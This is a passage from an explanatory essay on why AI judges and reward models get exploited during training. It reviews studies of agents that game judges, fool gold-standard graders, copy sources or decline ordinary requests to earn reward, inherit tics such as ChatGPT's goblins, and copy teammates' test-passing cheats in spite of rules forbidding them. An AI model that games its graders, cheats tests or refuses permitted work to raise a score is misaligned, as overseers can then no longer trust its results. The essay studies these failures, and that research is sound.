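Developers often try to avoid these problems by using a judge from a different model family, and some evidence supports this. Xu and colleagues found that external feedback significantly reduced self-bias and improved the results. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes report-writing skills that came to exploit the rubric used to score them, which an independent judge detected. After the researchers' system repaired the rubric by adding one check, a task-aware judge preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of pairs, excluding ties.

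Judges from different model families can still make the same errors, however. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) asked several models which items of a skill survived after an agent rewrote it. The main judge was GPT-5.6-Luna, which had also written the skills. A second GPT model agreed with it about which items survived 87% of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from another family, agreed 82% of the time. Agreement alone can't show whether the judges are right or make the same mistakes. Here they were probably right, because they could find the answer in the text they were given. When the researchers swapped in a skill for an unrelated task, so that every item should have been lost, the judges tested marked only about 1% of items as kept.

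The new judge also has to be competent. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that without a reference answer, a judge can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the problems, and that this limit explains more of the failures than general bias does. If so, a weaker model from another family could be a worse judge than the agent itself. More encouragingly, in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge that read the text of each skill but never saw it used ranked 108 of 126 pairs in the same order as performance on test tasks. The pairs reused the same skills many times, so they amount to far fewer than 126 independent comparisons, and the result concerns finished skills, not small revisions made to please that judge.

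Using a stronger judge, or one from a different model family, doesn't make up for missing evidence. In Park and Choi's experiment, the stronger model was separate from the agent but still couldn't predict how the simulated visitors would behave. Giving the judge a fresh context is a different remedy, which in the essay experiment brought its assessments close to those of human readers without changing the model.

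A second judge's effect on false passes depends on whether it replaces the first or joins it. With one judge that passes 40% of failures, the skill that fails 80% of the time has a recorded failure rate of 48%, and the agent keeps it. Replacing that judge with one from another family that also passes 40% leaves the rate at 48%, even if the new judge passes entirely different failures. If work must satisfy both judges and their errors are independent, only 16% of failures get through, so the recorded rate rises to 67% and the agent retires the skill. If both judges pass the same failures, the rate stays at 48% and the agent keeps the skill.

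## Training an agent against a judge: how fast and how far it is exploited

An agent in training tries far more answers than one that revises its work within a conversation. In Wang's training, the judge scored 64 solutions at each step, or 9,600 in a 150-step run. Any wrong answer that scored above its group's average became more likely at the next step. Wang ran this training with 12 pairings of agent and judge to find out what determines how soon and how badly a judge fails.

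### Twelve pairings of agent and judge

The two agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. To follow the judge's errors during training, Wang set a bar that 80% of right answers cleared at the start and counted the wrong answers that cleared it. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers above the bar before training and F is the share later on, the fooled fraction is

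(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

It runs from 0 (no worse than at the start) to 1 (every wrong answer accepted). The table lists the pairings from highest AUC to lowest, and "late" means steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Agent | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → late | Fooled fraction, late | Steps to reach 0.3 | Test accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 49 | 33% → 33% |
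| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 45 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 17 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 23 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 17 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 23 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 19 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 13 | 33% → 2% |
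| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 14 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 18 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 34 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 17 | 61% → 43% |

Acceptance of the test answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. But accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose more than 0.04 above its starting value in any of the 12 pairings, and it ended below that value in 10 of them.

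Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, to check whether the recipe was too short or too weak to teach the agents anything. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe works for that agent and the judges were the problem. The smaller agent gained only 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence against them. Its steep losses are better evidence, because it finished at 32% accuracy with the answer key but at 9% and 2% with the two weakest judges it faced.

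Accuracy on the training problems overstated how much the agent had improved. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller agent's training solutions went from 24% correct to 39%. The agent samples those solutions at random from its own probabilities, but on the test it always takes the most probable next token. When Wang tried both methods on the test problems at step 50, accuracy had risen by 13 percentage points with random sampling and by 0.4 with the most probable tokens. The agent was producing its most probable answers more consistently, but those answers were hardly better than before. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so it isn't a symptom of a bad judge.

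Most of the accepted wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 had the wrong set-up, such as a missing step, and 54 had an arithmetic slip. In every pairing but one, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, and in the exception the lengths were about equal. So these agents didn't gain their score by padding, which several judges favour in isolated tests. Some judges also accepted unfinished answers. The smallest judge accepted 97% of wrong solutions that were cut off at the length limit.

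### The judge, or the gap between judge and agent

The better a judge could tell right from wrong at the start, the less deeply the agent exploited it. The rank correlation between AUC and the late fooled fraction was −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, but it excludes zero. Poor judges also start with more false acceptances, but that alone can't explain the correlation because those are subtracted when the fooled fraction is calculated.

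The training method may explain this. Each solution's score counts only relative to its group's average, so a wrong solution is reinforced only if it scores well compared with the right ones in its group. With an AUC of 0.885, a wrong solution outscores a right one about one time in nine, and with an AUC of 0.677, about one time in three.

Within each model family, larger judges were exploited less. Against the smaller agent, the three Qwen2.5 judges ended at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 in order of size. Size was a poor predictor across families, though, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

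Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the agent. Developers would face that situation routinely if they used each generation of models to supervise the next. There is good reason to expect this effect, because as an agent improves, its remaining mistakes fall on harder problems, where a weaker judge is least able to check the work and has to go by how convincing it looks.

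Kenton and colleagues trained an agent, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on competition-style mathematics against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for training on the answer key, and then declined while its reward kept rising. When the judge was weakened further, the agent exploited it faster.

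Unlike Wang's agents, this one learned a good deal before it went wrong, and at its peak it was better at the problems than its judge. But the experiment doesn't establish that the skill gap between agent and judge determines how fast the judge is exploited. Weakening a judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap, so exploitation would speed up whichever of the two is the cause.

Wang's design tries to separate them by matching agents of different skill with different judges. It defines the gap as

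logit(judge's AUC) − logit(agent's accuracy),

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), so a larger number means that the judge is further ahead. On the gap account, a judge that is further ahead should hold out at least as long.

In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, however, the judge that was further ahead of its agent failed first. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with a gap of 2.40 over the smaller agent, reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 after 17 steps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with a gap of 1.49 over the larger agent, took 45 steps. In the other comparison, the judge with a gap of 1.76 failed after 14 steps and the one with a gap of 0.99 failed after 23.

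These comparisons are evidence against the gap account, but the 12 pairings together are inconclusive. With only two agents, the accuracy term has only two values, −0.71 for the smaller agent and 0.45 for the larger. For either agent alone, the gap is just the judge's AUC on a different scale, so both accounts rank the judges identically. Their rankings can differ only when judges paired with different agents are compared. Depth of exploitation had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap, weaker than its −0.69 correlation with AUC, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For speed, neither correlation clearly differs from zero.

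Wang also did not test a judge much weaker than its agent, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues most. Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its agent, and it was nearly as good at the task, solving 58.5% of the test problems compared with the agent's 61%. Its fooled fraction ended at 0.98, but the comparison judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, reached 0.97 with the same agent, so a weaker judge could hardly have done worse.

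Both accounts could be right in different conditions. Wang's agents barely improved, so the gap between them and their judges stayed roughly the same, while in the Gemini experiment the agent overtook its judge during the run. A decisive experiment would need to pair each judge with several agents of very different skill, including some that can solve far more of the problems than the judge can.

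### Errors that also convince other judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether an agent learns only the quirks of one judge, which would make its tricks easy to expose with another. The model, Qwen3 4B, served as its own judge. It answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its answers without an answer key and trained on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the inflation in acceptance disappeared.

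How far acceptance can outrun accuracy depends on how often the agent is wrong. Let a be the agent's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects. The excess of acceptance over accuracy is then

(1 − a)F − aM.

F can't exceed 1 and M can't be negative, so the excess is at most 1 − a. Training came close to this limit for the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning, where the excess reached 73.5 of a possible 79 percentage points. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the limit fell to 16 points, and the excess was 9. There was no excess on a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered truthfully.

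An accurate agent therefore has little to gain by exploiting its judge while it stays accurate. Zhou treats the limit on this gain as fixed because accuracy hardly changed in those runs. In Wang's worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, which raised the limit from 67 points to 98.

Zhou then showed the answers from before and after training to judges that had not been used in training. Converted to Wang's fooled fraction, the results are 0.73 for the model's own verdicts, 0.65 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.46 for Qwen3 14B and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang's transfer test gave similarly low fractions for another Llama judge, Llama 3.2 3B. They were 0.07 to 0.36 for wrong answers from training against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges, and 0.05 or less for those from training against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

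Llama's figure in Zhou's test was low, but the judge still lost most of its ability to tell which answers were right. After training, it accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48%, and about 65% of right ones, down from 75%. The difference between the two rates shrank from 27 percentage points to 8.

When Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still got through. If the judges' errors had been independent, 47% would have. So the shared errors did some harm, but most of the failure came from how many wrong answers each judge accepted by itself. Zhou attributes this to judges scoring plausibility instead of correctness. The same model rejects almost all of these answers if it first has to commit to its own answer, which fits that explanation.

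### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave an immediate Yes or No. A judge that reasons before answering might be harder to exploit, especially on tasks with no answer key to check its verdicts against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as writing tasks. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores and used them as judges to train three agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

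Most agents trained against judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning eventually earned the judge's maximum score of 9. Their gold-standard scores first rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With a larger judge, the decline started later and from a higher peak, but it happened in every run. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Agents trained against reasoning judges scored far higher by the gold standard than agents trained against judges without reasoning, and their scores kept rising to the end of training. This required judges that had learned from the large model's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to teach judges to reason, agents exploited them much as they had exploited judges without reasoning.

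The Llama agent trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround each refusal with text that led the judge to treat it as a correct and excellent response. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected followed this strategy. The large model used as the gold standard still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the strategy.

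The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. The agent won 89.6% of comparisons on its creative-writing questions, more than several much larger models from 2025 and a little below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It won 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama agent, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, found a similar strategy and did well on those prompts too, winning 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. The agents built on Qwen models didn't reach the same level on the benchmark, so training against a judge doesn't always produce such a strategy.

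The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. We would expect this pattern if a few rare answers score very highly, as in the earlier flattery example. A run that ended before the scores began rising quickly would have made the judge look much better.

A judge trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning most likely copies its weaknesses too, so exploits that work on the judge also work on the gold standard and go undetected. With the judges that did not reason, the exploits worked only on the judge, and the gold standard's scores revealed them. If this explanation is right, the experiment's headline comparison does not measure resistance to exploitation, because both kinds of judge were exploited and the gold standard could be used to detect it only for the judges that did not reason. The agents' success with GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges,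 suggests that some of these weaknesses are common to many models.

A gold standard made up of several unrelated models should be harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked their agents with a panel of three frontier judges from different families. The agents answered medical and science questions, and a verifier scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. With weak verifiers, agents made large gains that the panel didn't confirm, and the exploitation grew over training. Typically, the verifier gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts, or treated something implied as stated. Stronger verifiers reduced the problem considerably but didn't eliminate it. Even a verifier that applied the rubric perfectly would still reward answers with important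 faults that the rubric didn't mention.

### When cheap measures replace the judge

Calling a judge thousands of times is expensive, so developers sometimes reward features that a program can count and that usually accompany a good verdict. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3 8B on legal questions and rewarded citations, legal vocabulary and length. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a usable yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%. Accuracy among the usable answers rose from about 56% to 66%, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers.

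That reward neither required an answer nor gave credit for committing to one, so the agent could score well without fooling anyone.

Nagori (November 2026) found a similar loss in systems that answer questions from source documents. When trained on easily computed proxies for a judge's criteria, the answer generators learned to copy their sources, and accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21. Adding a formatting penalty raised copying from 0.27 to 0.99, probably because it reduced the reward for other strategies but not for copying.

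*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how this happens with Qwen3.5 9B. The reward there measures how well the source passages support an answer's sentences. A sentence copied from a passage is almost always supported by it, so the model can score well by copying, whether or not it can draw its own conclusions from the evidence. A penalty on copying reduced the copying rate to 11.8%, but the model then filled its answers with vacuous sentences (a 67.4% share) and declined 64.5% of the questions. Its reward was still 92 out of 100. A KL penalty kept copying at the level of the untrained model, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals rose.

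Such habits are hard to remove because the training method gives one reward to the whole answer. Every sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including the copied and empty ones, while a well-supported sentence that the model wrote itself becomes less likely if it is in a low-scoring answer.

Copying, refusing and saying nothing all avoid the risk of making an unsupported statement. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar shift in a run where a penalty on length led to overconfidence. In all these cases, the penalty changed which exploit was easiest but did not remove the incentive to exploit the reward.

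### Why agreement before training predicts so little

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with a gold standard on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues' results show that this agreement can be a poor guide to what happens in training. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 on their scale when two judges always agree.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the trained agents |
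|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deceptive answers |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

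The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed openly, while training against a judge with almost the lowest agreement produced an agent that deceived the gold standard itself.

Agreement counts a judge's errors but not how they are distributed, and an agent responds to the distribution. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and two judges each accept 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The first judge errs at random, so any wrong answer has a 10% chance of acceptance each time. The second always accepts wrong answers in a certain confident style, which make up a tenth of the wrong answers, and never accepts the others. On the starting agent's answers, the two judges have identical accuracy. Now let the score be the average of many verdicts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the judge voted eight times on each answer. A right answer scores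 0.9 with either judge. A wrong answer scores 0.1 with the first, while with the second it scores 1 in the confident style and 0 otherwise. The formula for KL-penalised training then gives these shares of right answers:

| β | Judge that errs at random | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 6% |

The second judge is useful at first, because the benefit of removing the wrong answers it rejects outweighs the harm from its blind spot. Under stronger pressure, the confident style takes over because it scores 1, while right answers score only 0.9. At the start, one answer in twenty has that style, so a test on a few hundred typical answers would find a modest number of these errors.

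Real judges make both kinds of error, and a low error rate offers less protection than it appears to. The 2026 paper *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested six judges on answers an agent gave before any training, half right and half wrong. The judges' accuracy ranged from 93% to 99%. One of them, a half-billion-parameter verifier that sees the correct answer, was right 98.5% of the time. At that rate it would misjudge about one solution in 64, or one per step in a run like Wang's. If those errors follow a pattern, the agent has plenty of opportunity to find it in 150 steps.

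Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, shows that a few patterned grading errors can change a model's behavior. In 814 training runs, models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. Changing a grader's verdicts on twelve correct training answers, all about the capitals of former states, raised the model's refusal rate on new questions of that kind from 5% to 90%. This change was not visible in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

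The judge that accepts the fewest wrong answers before training can accept the most afterwards. In Zhou's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 44% of its own wrong answers before training, the lowest rate of the three sizes compared, and 93% afterwards, the highest. The other two rose from 65% and 60%, both to 89%. Training changes the wrong answers, so a rejection rate measured on the old ones need not hold for the new ones. Fine-tuned judges have a related problem even when nobody is optimising against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that they do worse on questions they haven't seen and are hard to keep reliable on newer models' answers.

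Static measures still have some use. AUC separated the best of Wang's judges from the worst, and the judge with the highest AUC was a good choice. Zhou proposes measuring the share of all the agent's answers that are both wrong and accepted, which takes the agent into account as well as the judge. In the eight pairings Wang first used to compare such measures, Zhou's ranked the depth of exploitation somewhat better than AUC did (0.88 against 0.76), but eight pairings are too few to be confident that it is better.

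For small models, it is practical to run the training instead of predicting its outcome. Wang's runs and checks took a total of about 67 hours of processor time on one type of data-centre chip. But a trial run reveals only the exploits that the agent finds during it. Liu and colleagues wrote safeguards into their judges' instructions based on deceptive answers from preliminary runs, but the agents still found a strategy that got past them.

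## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond where it was rewarded

An evaluator can change an agent's behaviour on tasks the evaluator never scored. The change can also reach later models, and other agents that only read the first agent's work. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward meant for one optional personality led ChatGPT to mention goblins far more widely.

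### Goblins in ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

This didn't look alarming at the time, and the cause emerged only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which placed a system prompt (standing instructions) before the conversation. The Nerdy personality's prompt asked for a playful mentor passionate about science. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

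OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher. Rewarding a behaviour more highly tends to make it more common, but the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

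The comparison also can't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The habit would grow in either case, but if the reward favoured playfulness, it could promote other creatures once goblins were gone. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics.

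### From one prompt to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but over training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without that prompt. Shapira and colleagues assume in their theory that a model can adjust its answers to each prompt independently. If that were true here, mentions under other prompts would have stayed the same.

The likely reason is that the same weights produce every answer. Suppose goblins appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.03% of others, and training multiplies the odds of a goblin by ten everywhere. The rates become 17% and 0.3%. Both have grown by a similar factor, but goblins are still rare enough in the other answers that few users would notice.

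The released models changed much less evenly. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures reflect every difference in training between the two releases, so they don't contradict the ones from within a training run. They suggest that the habit spread most to styles close to Nerdy, or that other training held it back where a plain style was wanted.

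Liu's experiments couldn't distinguish carry-over between text and visual tasks from chance. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which took the goblin case as one of its starting points. They trained two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a single system prompt each time, and then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under the others.

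The habit spread much less with other training prompts. With one called Playful Mentor, the rate under the training prompt was 62 percentage points higher than the average elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the model's internal state under the training prompt resembles its state with no added system prompt. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the spread was generally wider when the two states were more alike.

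Judging by its name, Playful Mentor is similar to Nerdy, so on this evidence OpenAI's goblins should have stayed mostly within the Nerdy personality. Earlier training may explain why they didn't. Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under Playful Mentor as it would with no system prompt. Habits the model learned after that spread more widely. The difference between prompts fell from 62 to 51 points for goblins and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking. ChatGPT's personalities may have been closer to its default behaviour than Playful Mentor was to a small model's.

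The training method may also matter, because these models copied examples while the goblins came from a reward. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. By the end, the model cheated 50% of the time under the training prompt and 54% of the time under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

Shared weights make this kind of spread possible but not inevitable. When Zhao and colleagues penalised a Qwen model for changing how it behaved without a system prompt, goblin mentions fell from 39% to 4.5% under prompts not used in training but stayed near 60% under the training prompt. The weights could hold the habit in one context, but nothing in ordinary training kept it there.

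### From one model to the next

A habit can also pass to a new model when developers reuse some of an existing model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded tic becomes more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become training examples, and training on them makes the tic more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

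Copying alone shouldn't make a habit grow. A model that learns perfectly from examples with goblins in 1% of them will mention goblins 1% of the time. For the habit to grow, the examples must contain more goblins than the model's usual answers, either because an evaluator selected them or because they came from a setting like the Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses raised the average number of goblin mentions across ChatGPT's traffic to about 2.9 times the average in the other personalities. A model trained on a sample of that traffic, with the system prompts removed, would learn to mention goblins at the higher rate with every user. OpenAI hasn't said where its examples came from or whether it kept their system prompts.

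OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. They could have dropped without any change to the model's weights. If Nerdy's users had switched to personalities with the average rate of mentions, the total would have fallen by about two thirds.

OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures. Once a reward is removed, the habit it taught fades only if another reward favours answers without the habit, or if a KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference policy from before the habit formed.

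A model that never receives the reward can then learn the habit from old examples. Suppose 80% of each model's examples come from the previous model and the rest contain no goblins. If each model copies its examples exactly, the habit remains at 51% of its original level after three generations.

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy excluded from the comparison. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, which quotes the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it.

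The rise in GPT-5.5 looks like inheritance through data, but it could have come from either route. A model that never launched with Nerdy may still have trained with the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 did. Separating the routes would take four versions of the model, covering every combination of training with or without the reward and with or without the creature examples. OpenAI also published no absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could be from 4 mentions per million responses to 11, or from 4 per hundred to 11. Without those rates and the reward's preference rate, we can't test the case against the strict definition of amplification, though it clearly meets the looser one.

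OpenAI filtered examples with creature words out of the training data for later models. Such a filter can miss a creature that isn't on its list, and may also miss signals that no reader would recognise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a second copy of the model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones.

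This hidden transfer may happen only under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The effect disappeared when training updated all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the most reliable effects, because its methods aren't public. It is therefore unknown whether filtered data could pass a habit of mentioning goblins from one ChatGPT model to the next.

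### From one agent to another

Agents that share their work can pass on a habit without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6-luna. Each received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, so in practice it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

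When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions, which told only team members that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. A later experiment measured the effect of one teammate's cheat more fairly by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the file. In that experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheats, and 96% did when it contained one.

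### What acceptance adds to imitation

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns how to pass the faulty test. If the cheat is labeled "accepted", the agent also learns that the evaluator allows it. To separate the effects of these two pieces of information, Vaid varied what agents learned about whether the cheat was accepted. The table combines several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

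| What accompanied the cheat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| "Accepted" label and the sentence on acceptance | 96% |
| The sentence only | 88% |
| The label only | 81% |
| Neither | 64% |
| Acceptance, then a note that an audit had reversed it | 68% |
| A label from an AI reviewer, nearly always "rejected" | 34% |

Imitation accounts for much of the effect, since 64% of agents cheated with no sign that anyone had accepted the code. Labeling the cheat "accepted" raised the rate further and made it harder to reduce. After an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label.

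The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw its verdicts cheated. A rejected cheat no longer looks permitted, but agents can still see how it was done and run the visible tests to confirm that it works. Meanwhile, honest work keeps failing. When agents saw six honest teammates fail and had no cheat to copy, 14% cheated, compared with none when the file was empty.

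Cheating can spread widely by imitation, even when the examples are unlabelled. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

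An evaluator also influences what spreads by deciding which work other agents see. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models that learned to trick a flawed test program, then gave their passing code to other models as reference material. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks and an agent sees k programs. It sees a hack with a probability of about kx, and then copies it with probability θ. If the agent's own work passes with probability u, the next fraction of hacks is roughly

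(kθ / u) × x.

Hacks become more common if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five programs in view (k = 5) and a 10% chance of copying (θ = 0.1), the factor is 0.63 for an agent whose own work passes 80% of the time (u = 0.8) and 1.67 for one whose work passes 30% of the time (u = 0.3). Hacks should therefore spread most easily on hard tasks, where less honest work passes to dilute them. Hu and colleagues found this in chains of agents where each learned from the one before. On hard tasks, one hack became more common among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents even after the original hacker had left the chain, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no honest program can pass.

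Models differ widely in how readily they copy hacks they have seen. In Vaid's test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of Hu and colleagues' hacks in 52% to 85% of its first attempts, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and the evaluator returned the errors, it then used the hack in 15% of cases after seeing three examples and 25% after seeing ten.

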